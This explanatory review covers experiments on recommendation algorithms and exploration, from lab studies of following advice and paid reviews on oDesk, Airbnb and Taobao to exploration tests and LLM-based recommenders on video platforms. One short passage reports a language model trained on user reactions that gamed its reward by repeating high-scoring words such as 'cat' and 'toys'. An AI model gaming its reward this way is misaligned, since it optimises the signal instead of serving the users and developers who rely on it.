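The theory assumes that users know what rule a platform follows. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tests whether people can at least learn from experience which of two recommenders serves them better. The analysis covers 284 participants, who repeatedly chose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant, given her attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

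Participants adapted to the biased algorithm, taking its top recommendation 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the other algorithm. Even so, the lotteries they chose from its lists were worth about $0.70 less on average.

Participants then received $1, which they could spend to improve their chances of getting the algorithm they preferred in the last ten rounds. They spent an average of $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm, and the amount was almost unrelated to how much that algorithm had helped them. Schleef concludes that letting consumers choose between algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

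That conclusion may be too strong, because the better algorithm cost too much to be worth buying on financial grounds, whatever the participant's attitude to risk. Perfectly rational participants would all have spent nothing, so their spending would not have reflected the algorithm's value to them either. The drop in compliance is more informative, but these participants could read the odds of every lottery on the list, while a diner who gets a recommendation for an untested restaurant can't check the odds that it is good.

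### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to have tested an incentive-compatible exploration policy by giving its recommendations to a sequence of people. Such a test would need a platform that learns from participants' choices and outcomes, as in the problem described in *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit* (2024).

In the experiments by Ziegler and by Dasgupta and colleagues, the computer had the answer from the start, so participants' choices gave it no new information. Hoelzemann and Klein's players produced information for one another, but no platform decided what each player could see.

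A first experiment could use the running example. User 1 finds out what option 1 is worth, and user 2 sees either that outcome or a recommendation from a rule she knows. In theory, user 2 should try option 2 in one-third of groups when she sees the outcome and in nearly two-thirds when she sees the recommendation. Researchers could then recommend option 2 more often after good outcomes, to see whether compliance falls once the advice stops being in user 2's interest. They could also test whether user 3 follows advice that is attractive only because user 2 may have explored.

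### Small stakes and short horizons

Even that experiment would leave some of the most important questions open. Participants in the study by Dasgupta and colleagues earned an average of £2.36 for about 14 minutes, and roughly half failed an attention check at the end. With so little at stake, people may follow advice because a bad result hardly matters, or ignore it because working out what it implies isn't worth the effort. Compliance could therefore be higher or lower when people are choosing an expensive dinner, and these experiments give even less guidance about choosing a medical treatment.

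Participants also have little reason to doubt the rules. The researcher explains them, often tests whether people understand them, and has no product to sell. Such experiments can measure how people respond to a rule they believe, but not whether they would believe a company that announced the same rule.

Some of the theory needs far more users than a laboratory can recruit. In an earlier example, trying a new option once under the compounding method of Sellke and Slivkins takes about four times as many users as the whole experiment by Bohren and colleagues had. A sequence of 30 people also ends before most of the benefits of exploration arrive, because they keep accumulating for later users, which is exploration's main advantage over transparency.

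A short experiment cannot show how trust changes over months. Ziegler's participants became more cautious after they received bad advice and their partner did not, but they couldn't switch to another source of advice. A real user who has several bad dinners on a platform's recommendation may stop using it, and the platform then loses both a customer and a source of information.

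## Field experiments that paid for trials or reviews

People have more at stake in real markets than in a laboratory, and researchers can follow them for months. The field studies closest to the theory examine payments for information that later users will see, but they do not test recommendation policies.

### Paying for first jobs

An employer who hires a beginner risks paying for bad work. If the work is good and the employer says so publicly, other employers learn whom to hire and the worker can ask for higher wages. The first employer gets little of this benefit, so employers may hire too few beginners. In the earlier models' terms, the employers are the users and the workers are the options.

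Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this on oDesk, a website where employers hire people for remote work. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs and randomly hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less. Those who did the work received a public rating from one to five. Half of those hired could get only a short compliment with their rating. The other half could also get a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four, because an ethics committee did not allow detailed comments on weaker workers.

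The table shows how the applicants fared over the next two months, leaving out the experimental job itself.

| | Found a job | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginners** | | |
| Not hired by Pallais | 12% | $10 |
| Hired, short comment | 30% | $27 |
| Hired, eligible for a detailed comment | 30% | $30 |
| **Workers with previous oDesk jobs** | | |
| Not hired by Pallais | 55% | $121 |
| Hired, short comment | 53% | $101 |
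| Hired, eligible for a detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

In Pallais's field experiment, getting a first job nearly tripled beginners' later earnings. Another ordinary rating had no detectable effect for experienced workers, but a detailed comment helped them. Averaged over everyone Pallais hired, the job raised earnings by about $20 over the next two months and $66 over the next six. Each hire cost about $17.

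The timing suggests that employers responded to the ratings. They could see at once that Pallais had hired someone, but the rating appeared only nine to eleven days after the work began. The hired workers were no more likely than the others to find outside jobs in the first week, but they were more likely to do so in the week after the ratings appeared. Employers also responded to the comments. Among workers with high ratings, a comment saying that the worker had missed a deadline lowered earnings by about $35 over two months, while one saying that the worker had met it raised them by $24.

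Only part of the gain came from employers' better information. The hired workers sent nearly twice as many applications as the others, while their success rate per application rose by only about a tenth after adjusting for differences between jobs and workers. They may have applied more because good ratings improved their chances, or because getting one job encouraged them.

### What the market gained

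A worker who gets a job because of a good rating may be taking it from someone else. To measure the gain to the whole market, Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories before and after the experiment. Employment rose more in the categories where the hired workers usually looked for jobs. The estimated increase across the market was 950 hours a week, almost as much as the 1,010 extra hours the hired workers put in, so they seem to have displaced few other workers.

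The experiment is an unusually clean test of the value of a first trial because the data the workers entered were useless, so any benefit had to come from what happened afterwards. Pallais's middle estimate for the following six months is below.

| Benefit or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages from the additional work | $52,000 |
| Employers' profits from the additional work | $2,800 |
| Value of the workers' time in that work | −$24,700 |
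| Profits employers could have made elsewhere | −$1,400 |
| Value of the workers' time in the experimental jobs | −$7,200 |
| Time spent managing the experimental jobs | −$800 |
| Net gain | $20,700 |

The table excludes the wages Pallais paid because they are a transfer from one person to another. The net gain ranges from $2,700 to $37,700, depending on the assumed value of people's time.

This range understates the uncertainty. Pallais hired workers at random but did not randomize hiring across job categories, so the market estimate relies on the categories otherwise following their earlier trends. The estimated increase of 950 hours is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. Under the middle assumptions, the experiment needed about 28% of the estimated increase to break even, and the interval includes values below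 that. The evidence that hired workers benefited is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the market did.

Some workers probably lost income. Average wages fell in the most affected categories, which benefited employers at the expense of other workers. Hired workers rated one or two stars later earned $23 less than the control group, although they might have earned less anyway.

### Paying for first reviews

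Pallais paid for both the trial and the evaluation. It is cheaper to wait until somebody tries an option at their own expense and then pay only for the review. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2023) analyzes an experiment of this kind that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016. It covered about 655,000 listings that had received guests but no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review after eight or nine days. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

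The coupon raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24% to 37%. The average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars because the offer drew more reviews from guests with middling experiences. Fradkin and Holtz guess that the programme cost about $250,000, or roughly $6 per additional review. About two-thirds of the guests who earned a coupon would have written a review after an ordinary reminder.

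In *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, Fradkin and Holtz found that an additional review increased a listing's bookings over the next 120 days by about 9%. However, these stays were shorter, and the total number of nights booked did not detectably change. A home can host only one party a night, so more interest from guests does not always lead to more nights sold.

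Later guests did not choose better either. They complained as often as guests at the other listings. Over the following year, they spent 1.4% fewer nights in Airbnb properties, or about 1% fewer after adjusting for the kind of guest and trip. Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign of slightly worse matches. One possible reason is that coupon reviews were too generous. Among reviews with the same number of stars, those from the coupon group followed worse stays.

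Fradkin and Holtz conclude that the programme did not benefit Airbnb or its users, but their evidence on revenue is less decisive. Their estimates imply that an additional review changed a host's revenue over 120 days by between a loss of about $90 and a gain of about $150. If Airbnb kept 10% of that revenue, a gain of $60, which is within this range, would have covered the $6 cost of the review. But some of the extra bookings may have come from other Airbnb listings, in which case Airbnb gained less than this calculation implies.

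### Why one more review mattered so little

Most of the listings would soon have been reviewed even without the coupon. Nearly half already had other bookings when the first guest left, and any of those guests might write a review. Eventually, 73% of listings in the control group got a review, compared with 78% in the coupon group. The median first review came only six days sooner with the coupon.

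Airbnb's display also hid most of the new information. It showed a star rating only after three reviews, and rounded the average to the nearest half star. If a listing had two five-star reviews and a coupon brought in a third, the listing would show 4.5 stars whether the third review gave four stars (an average of 4.67) or three (4.33). Later guests would have to read the text to notice any difference. Airbnb has since switched to two decimal places, so the same programme might have a larger effect today.

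### Letting sellers pay

In March 2012 the Chinese marketplace Taobao let sellers offer a small rebate, in cash or as a coupon, to buyers who wrote an informative review. The seller deposited the money in advance, and Taobao used software to award it based on the review's length and content, regardless of whether the review was favourable.

A rebate for leaving a review should appeal mainly to good sellers. Suppose each rebate costs 1, a favourable review brings in 3 of later profit, and an unfavourable one loses 3. A seller who pleases 90% of customers gains 1.4 on average from each review she pays for, while one who pleases 60% loses 0.4. If buyers understand this, they can treat the rebate as a sign of quality before they read any reviews. But this sign may be unreliable. *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) cites an earlier model by Li in which bad sellers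 offer rebates too, because buyers avoid anyone who does not.

Li and colleagues studied about seven million purchases from 12,857 Taobao sellers between September 2012 and February 2013. Sales of an item were nearly 30% higher (36% in the version published in 2020) in months when the seller offered a rebate on it. The increase was largest for phones and jeans and negligible for memory cards, which vary less in quality. The typical cash rebate was 1 yuan, while the typical item cost about 68, so few buyers can have been motivated by the money. Ratings without text, which never earned a rebate, also rose by about 14%.

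This study is observational, because the sellers chose when to offer rebates. Li and colleagues compare each item with itself in other months, which removes lasting differences between sellers and products. Rebates on masks and jeans often came with price cuts. Li and colleagues adjust for prices, but their estimates may still include the effects of other changes a seller made at the same time to attract buyers, such as better photographs.

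The rebate also seems to be a weak sign of quality. About 61% of sellers offered one at least once, and a seller whose share of positive ratings was one percentage point higher had only about 6% higher odds of offering one on a given item. The true relationship between quality and rebates may be stronger, because ratings are a crude measure of quality on a site where 99% of them are positive. Still, such a weak signal seems unlikely to explain the whole 30% increase in sales.

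### Whether payment buys praise

Liu and colleagues' model of reward drift assumes that paid users exaggerate how much they liked an option. The field evidence suggests that this depends on who pays and on what condition. On Taobao, reviews became longer when a seller offered a rebate, but the share of positive ratings for the same item fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all ratings were already positive, so exaggeration could hardly have raised this share, and the lack of an increase is only weak evidence against exaggeration.

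In a field experiment on eBay by Cabral and Li (2012), sellers offered buyers money for leaving any feedback. According to Li and colleagues, feedback became more frequent and more favourable, but buyers paid no more for the goods. They suggest that buyers may have feared losing the money if they criticized the seller, since eBay did not enforce payment. Taobao, by contrast, guaranteed payment. Airbnb guests had even less reason to flatter the host, because their coupon came from Airbnb.

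The lower average rating in the Airbnb experiment does not prove that payment left reviews unbiased. A coupon can draw reviews from less satisfied guests, which lowers the average, while also leading some of them to rate their stays too generously. That generosity would explain why coupon reviews followed worse stays than other reviews with the same number of stars, although guests who need a reminder may be more lenient even without a coupon.

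Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited US businesses from making an incentive depend on whether a review is positive or negative, even by implication. FTC guidance in the National Law Review gives the example of a $5 coupon offered with the request to "tell us how much you loved your visit". A business may pay for reviews if the payment doesn't depend on the opinion, but failing to disclose the payment can still break the law. BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Incentivized Reviews* put the maximum penalty at $51,744 per violation.

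### Which options are worth paying for

The oDesk and Airbnb results probably differ mainly because of what would have happened without the payment. Only 12% of the beginners whom Pallais did not hire found any oDesk job within two months. Every Airbnb listing in the experiment had already attracted a guest, and most went on to get a review. A payment for exploration is worth most when users would otherwise leave the option untried, as in the models. Airbnb's programme excluded listings that nobody had booked, because they had no guests to send a coupon to.

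Fradkin and Holtz suggest other ways to help such listings, including subsidies for first bookings, better positions in search results, and "mystery shoppers" who inspect new homes. Giving away products in return for reviews would also pay for the trial. Amazon, Wayfair and Walmart all use incentives to collect reviews, but Fradkin and Holtz found no evidence on whether these programmes help the market. A good test would randomly select products with few or no sales, and measure later customers' returns and repeat purchases as well as the number of reviews. It would also track rival products, since a free sample adds little if it only moves sales from one good product to another.

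Sellers can fund some trials and reviews themselves. A Taobao seller profits from later sales, so she has a reason to pay for early reviews. A beginner on oDesk also had much to gain from a first rating, but she could not pay an employer to take the risk of hiring her because the site did not allow negative wages. But sellers have no reason to pay for reviews that would expose their faults. A platform may have to collect those itself, and a coupon may not be enough. Even in Airbnb's coupon group, guests who had complained to the company were less likely than others to leave a review.

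## Measurements of exploration on live platforms

Video platforms can measure exploration on millions of people, usually with split tests. In a split test, the platform randomly gives some users a new version of its recommendation system, leaves others with the old one, and compares the two groups. This works well for most changes but badly for exploration, because what the platform learns from one group also improves its recommendations to the other.

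To see the problem in the running example, suppose user 1 has found that option 1 is worth 0.8. A thousand more users then arrive, half in a treatment group and half in a control group. The first is in the treatment group, and the platform has her try option 2.

| | Expected total payoff, treatment group | Expected total payoff, control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody explores | 400 | 400 | 0 |
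| She explores, and both groups benefit from the result | 449.6 | 450 | −0.4 |
| She explores, and only the treatment group benefits | 449.6 | 400 | +49.6 |

An ordinary split test corresponds to the middle row. Exploration raises each group's total by about 50, but the test shows a loss of 0.4. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, note that ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement or a negative one. A company that relied on such tests would explore too little, even if it had none of the commercial reasons to under-explore described earlier.

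### Dividing users and content

Su and colleagues at Google tested exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided both the users and the videos into groups, so that each group of users could see only its own group of videos. They often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group.

Each group in the test needs the same share of users as of videos. Suppose a platform has 100,000 new videos and a million users who each see two exploratory videos a day. Each new video then gets 20 exploratory views a day. If only 5% of users explored, and their views were spread across all the new videos, each video would get one view a day and the test would show almost no effect. If those users explored only 5% of the new videos, each of those videos would get 20 views a day.

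In the main test, the control group used the existing system, which had no explicit exploration. For the treatment group, the platform reserved some places in the feed for videos that were new or had received few positive reactions. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it lost access to these places and competed with all the others. Su and colleagues counted only reactions after that point, so a video could not succeed just because the platform kept promoting it.

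| Positive reactions after exploration ended | Period | Change in the number of videos with more than this |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore uncovered major hits as well as videos with a modest following. The short-term gap also widened over time, because creators in the treatment group made more videos that found an audience.

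But people have limited time to watch videos, so the new successes must have partly displaced others. These counts don't show whether viewers liked the new successes better than the ones they displaced, and Su and colleagues give no figures for how much the reserved places worsened viewers' experience.

### Whether viewers benefit

To measure how the supply of videos affects viewers' satisfaction, Su and colleagues ran a four-week test in which they hid a random share of all videos from each treated user. Fewer people had a satisfying experience on the platform each day, as predicted from surveys, and the loss grew over time. The loss was also roughly proportional to the share of videos hidden.

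Su and colleagues infer from hiding videos at random that exploration benefits viewers by giving them more videos to enjoy. This is plausible, but random hiding also removes proven favourites, while exploration mostly adds videos that nobody knows much about. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off once there are enough videos.

They show the size of the effect only in charts, but Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap (2026) published figures from a similar test in *The Price of Isolation*. Hiding a random 10% of content from each viewer reduced view time by 1.18% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 1.9%). Hiding 5% had no detectable effect.

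The loss was small because a large catalogue usually contains a good substitute for a missing item. In the model Shen and colleagues use, engagement depends on the best match among the available items. Their estimates imply that view time is proportional to about the fifteenth root of the number of items. If the same relationship held when items were added, doubling their number would raise view time by only about 5%.

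Su and colleagues also tested the value of exploration data more directly:

1. One group of users got recommendations from a system that explored, and another from the existing system. The platform kept the two groups' data separate.
2. It trained one model on each set of data.
3. It used both models to make recommendations without any exploration, and compared users' satisfaction.

Neither model explored in the last step, so any difference between them came from their training data. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration data, and its advantage kept growing over three months. This comes close to measuring the benefit that the theory attributes to exploration, although the size of the benefit is again shown only in a chart.

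### Adding exploration to an existing ranking

Reserving places in the feed is a crude way to explore. Su and colleagues also tested a *neural linear bandit*, a form of Thompson sampling that fits into an existing recommendation system.

The existing model describes each pairing of a user and a video by a list of numbers, φ, and uses it to predict whether the user will finish the video. The bandit replaces this prediction with a random draw from a bell curve centred on it. The variance of the curve is

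σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ,

where σ² is a constant and Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over all past data, plus a tiny adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. The platform then ranks videos by their draws.

If φ were the number 1 for every pairing, Σ would be about n after n observations, and the standard deviation would be σ/√n. When φ is a longer list of numbers, the variance is larger for pairings unlike those the platform has seen. In practice, it was larger for new and unpopular videos, which were therefore more likely to get a high random draw.

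When Su and colleagues divided both users and videos, the bandit increased the number of videos that passed 100 positive reactions within a week by 5.3%, and the number that passed 1,000 by 5.7%. The reserved places had a much larger effect.

They also ran an ordinary six-week split test of the bandit. Positive reactions to recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose.

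This test couldn't detect what exploration did for other users, so the explorers seem to have gained. Su and colleagues suggest that people discovered new interests and preferred fresh videos. If so, the old system was recommending too narrow a range of videos even to serve the users watching them, and some exploration required no sacrifice from those users.

### The cost of a divided test

Dividing the content leaves each user with less to choose from. Shen and colleagues measured this drawback by giving every group the same recommendation policy and varying the number of creators whose new or little-seen posts each group could see. The smallest group also had fewer viewers, so only the first two rows of the table isolate the effect of having less content.

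| Viewers in the group | Creators they could see | Time spent on these posts | Posts watched to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | baseline | baseline |
| 10% | 10% | −12.3% | −19.0% |
| 2% | 2% | −29.8% | −41.8% |

The effect on the whole feed was far smaller, partly because people watched slightly more established content instead.

In a test of exploration, both groups lose about the same amount, so most of this loss cancels out when they are compared. But the result applies to a platform with much less new content than the real one. Finding one more good video may matter more when there are fewer alternatives. If so, a divided test would overstate the benefit of exploration.

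Larger groups reduce the problem but allow fewer tests at once. Shen and colleagues estimate that to keep the loss of view time below 5%, each group would need 47% of all viewers and creators, so the platform could run only one such test at a time.

### How creators respond to attention

In the basic model, the options are fixed, but creators on a video platform may post more if people watch their work. Exploration can then increase the supply as well as reveal which content is good.

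In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that picks 200 suitable users for each new video on Kwai, a short-video platform. These recommendations make up 2% of what users see. They split both users and creators into groups and compared the system with one that already favoured new videos.

The first version increased the number of new videos shown at least 1,000 times by 11.7%. Four later improvements brought the total increase to about 26%. The new system accounts for at most 200 of each video's showings, so the ordinary recommendation system must have recommended the videos afterwards. After 21 days, 2.9% more creators were posting each day. Chen and colleagues say little about viewers, except that daily use and watch time did not decrease.

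A platform must also pick explorers who will open the app. Only 49% of the users picked for these videos without a forecast of who would open the app did so the next day, compared with 82% of those picked with one.

*SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) reports that Meta first showed new videos to the creator's social connections, and then to people similar to those who had responded well. The distribution of new videos rose by 36%, and the engagement rate on them did not fall. A creator's friends may enjoy a video that strangers would skip, so they lose little by seeing it first. Differences in taste help exploration in the earlier models for the same reason.

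Shen and colleagues observed the opposite change. When the test limited creators' audiences, those whose new posts got 32% less view time posted 2.4% less, and those whose new posts got 46% less view time posted 3.6% less. Creators thus posted less when they got less attention, but the percentage drop in posting was much smaller than the drop in view time.

In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues measured how viewers respond to seeing less popular creators on a video platform where anyone can upload. For eight days in January 2021, the platform hid a random 15% of its most popular creators from a tenth of its users. These users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos of their own. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing very popular creators discourages people from competing with them.

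The additional videos came from the viewers in the treatment group. The experiment did not measure how the less popular creators responded to their extra exposure. The platform also did not choose replacements based on what it might learn from them, so the 1.34% is the loss from withholding popular content, not an estimate of the loss from well-designed exploration.

### Language models that suggest new interests

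*Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes exploring a user's interests from exploring a platform's content. If a platform shows a jazz fan a popular cooking video, it mainly learns whether she likes cooking. Much of the benefit goes to her through better recommendations later, so she has more reason to accept the experiment than a user who visits only once.

Recommendation systems trained on past behaviour rarely suggest anything very different from it. Language models can use general knowledge to predict what else a person might like. They give the platform some information about an option before anybody tries it, much as Pandora's musicologists do in the work of Che and Hörner.

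*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses one language model to propose new topics and another to select those that users would probably like. In live tests on a short-video platform, the system recommended a larger share of videos on topics new to the user than any of the existing systems in the comparison. Users also responded better to its recommendations than to those of systems designed for exploitation.

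An earlier attempt to train the first model directly on users' reactions failed. The model began to repeat words that had scored highly, such as "cat" and "toys", and the share of its answers in the required format fell from over 99% to 2%.

*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) describes a system that also takes frames from the videos as input. In a live test of over 30 days, its recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of existing exploration systems.

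The effects on total viewing are small. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to summarize each user's interests and suggest new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, or about 1.4 seconds per hour of viewing, and the number of topics people engaged with rose by the same percentage. *NEXT* (2026) found larger effects from a model that reasons about which video should follow another. On a platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53%, or 19 seconds per hour, and people saw 0.51% more distinct videos.

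In the test of interest summaries, users saw 41% fewer videos based on the suggested new interests than videos based on their existing ones, but they were 13.6% more likely to watch the new-interest videos they did see. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the usual ranking system overlooks content people would like. That may be true, but the system had already filtered out many of the exploratory videos. Those that remained may have been unusually good, so showing more exploratory videos could lower the watch rate.

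### What viewing figures leave out

Most of these tests measure engagement, while a social planner would maximize users' payoffs. Users may watch longer out of habit without enjoying it more, or watch less because they found what they wanted sooner. The satisfaction measure that Su and colleagues use is better, but it counts satisfied users without measuring how much each one gained.

The companies also test their own systems and decide what to publish, so exploration systems that failed may never appear in a paper. The work at Snap is a partial exception, since its main result is a downside of exploration. Several published charts have no usable scale.

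Zeng and colleagues explain that on the platform they studied, a recommended video starts playing at once, so every recommendation leads to at least a few seconds of viewing. Users can swipe to the next video or leave, but they cannot refuse a video before it starts. The incentive-compatibility condition therefore hardly limits the platform, and these tests have no equivalent of the compliance rates measured in the laboratory. The tests provide evidence that exploration is useful, but little evidence that a diner would accept a recommendation to explore when a mistake would waste her evening.

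### Whether recommendations change beliefs

If users can refuse a recommendation, a platform that relies on persuasion has to change what they believe about the option. Recommendations might instead work just by making users notice the option. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in a six-month field experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not show them.

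For each of about a thousand users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film in each group to each of these sets:

- **Control:** the site neither recommended the film nor asked about it.
- **Survey only:** the site could show the user the film's title and poster and ask how much she expected to like it.
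- **Recommendation:** the site could ask about the film and also include it in her "top picks".

The table covers groups in which the site asked about or recommended at least one film. The stricter measure uses viewing dates and users' earlier reports that they had not seen the film. The other measure counts any new rating, so it may include films that users had watched long before.

| Set | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, based on ratings |
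|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

By the stricter measure, recommending a film more than doubled the chance that a user watched it, while briefly drawing attention to it in a survey had little effect.

The evidence that recommendations worked by changing beliefs is weaker. Aridor and colleagues asked users about the same films before and after a recommendation. On average, recommendations did not detectably change users' uncertainty or bring their expected ratings closer to the site's predictions, but they did have an effect when users were very uncertain. At the highest level of uncertainty, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by an estimated 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating an estimated 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

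These changes in belief are too small to explain the extra viewing. In the same data, users were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to watch a film if they expected to rate it one star higher, and about 3 points less likely if they were completely uncertain than if they were certain. The measured changes would therefore raise the chance of watching by only about 0.1 points, while recommendations raised it by 1.2 points for comparable films.

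The survey may have missed the largest changes, because users who watched a film soon after a recommendation did not answer the second question about it. Recommendations also led users to look for more information, raising the share of films whose details page a user opened by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Users who opened a page became more certain about the film. But recommended films appeared on the home page and survey films did not, so some of the difference may still be due to extra attention.

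Aridor and colleagues conclude that information matters more than attention. In a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), they add that this is particularly true for less experienced consumers. This is encouraging for exploration, which mostly concerns options that users know little about. However, MovieLens recommended films predicted to appeal to users, and exploratory recommendations might change beliefs less.

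*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) provides data on what users expect from films they have not seen, and describes a way to collect such data that any site with a recommendation system could use. For example, a restaurant site could ask diners what they expect from a new restaurant before and after recommending it, and then see who goes. This would also help the site estimate how much it would have to pay the diners who still don't go to try the restaurant.
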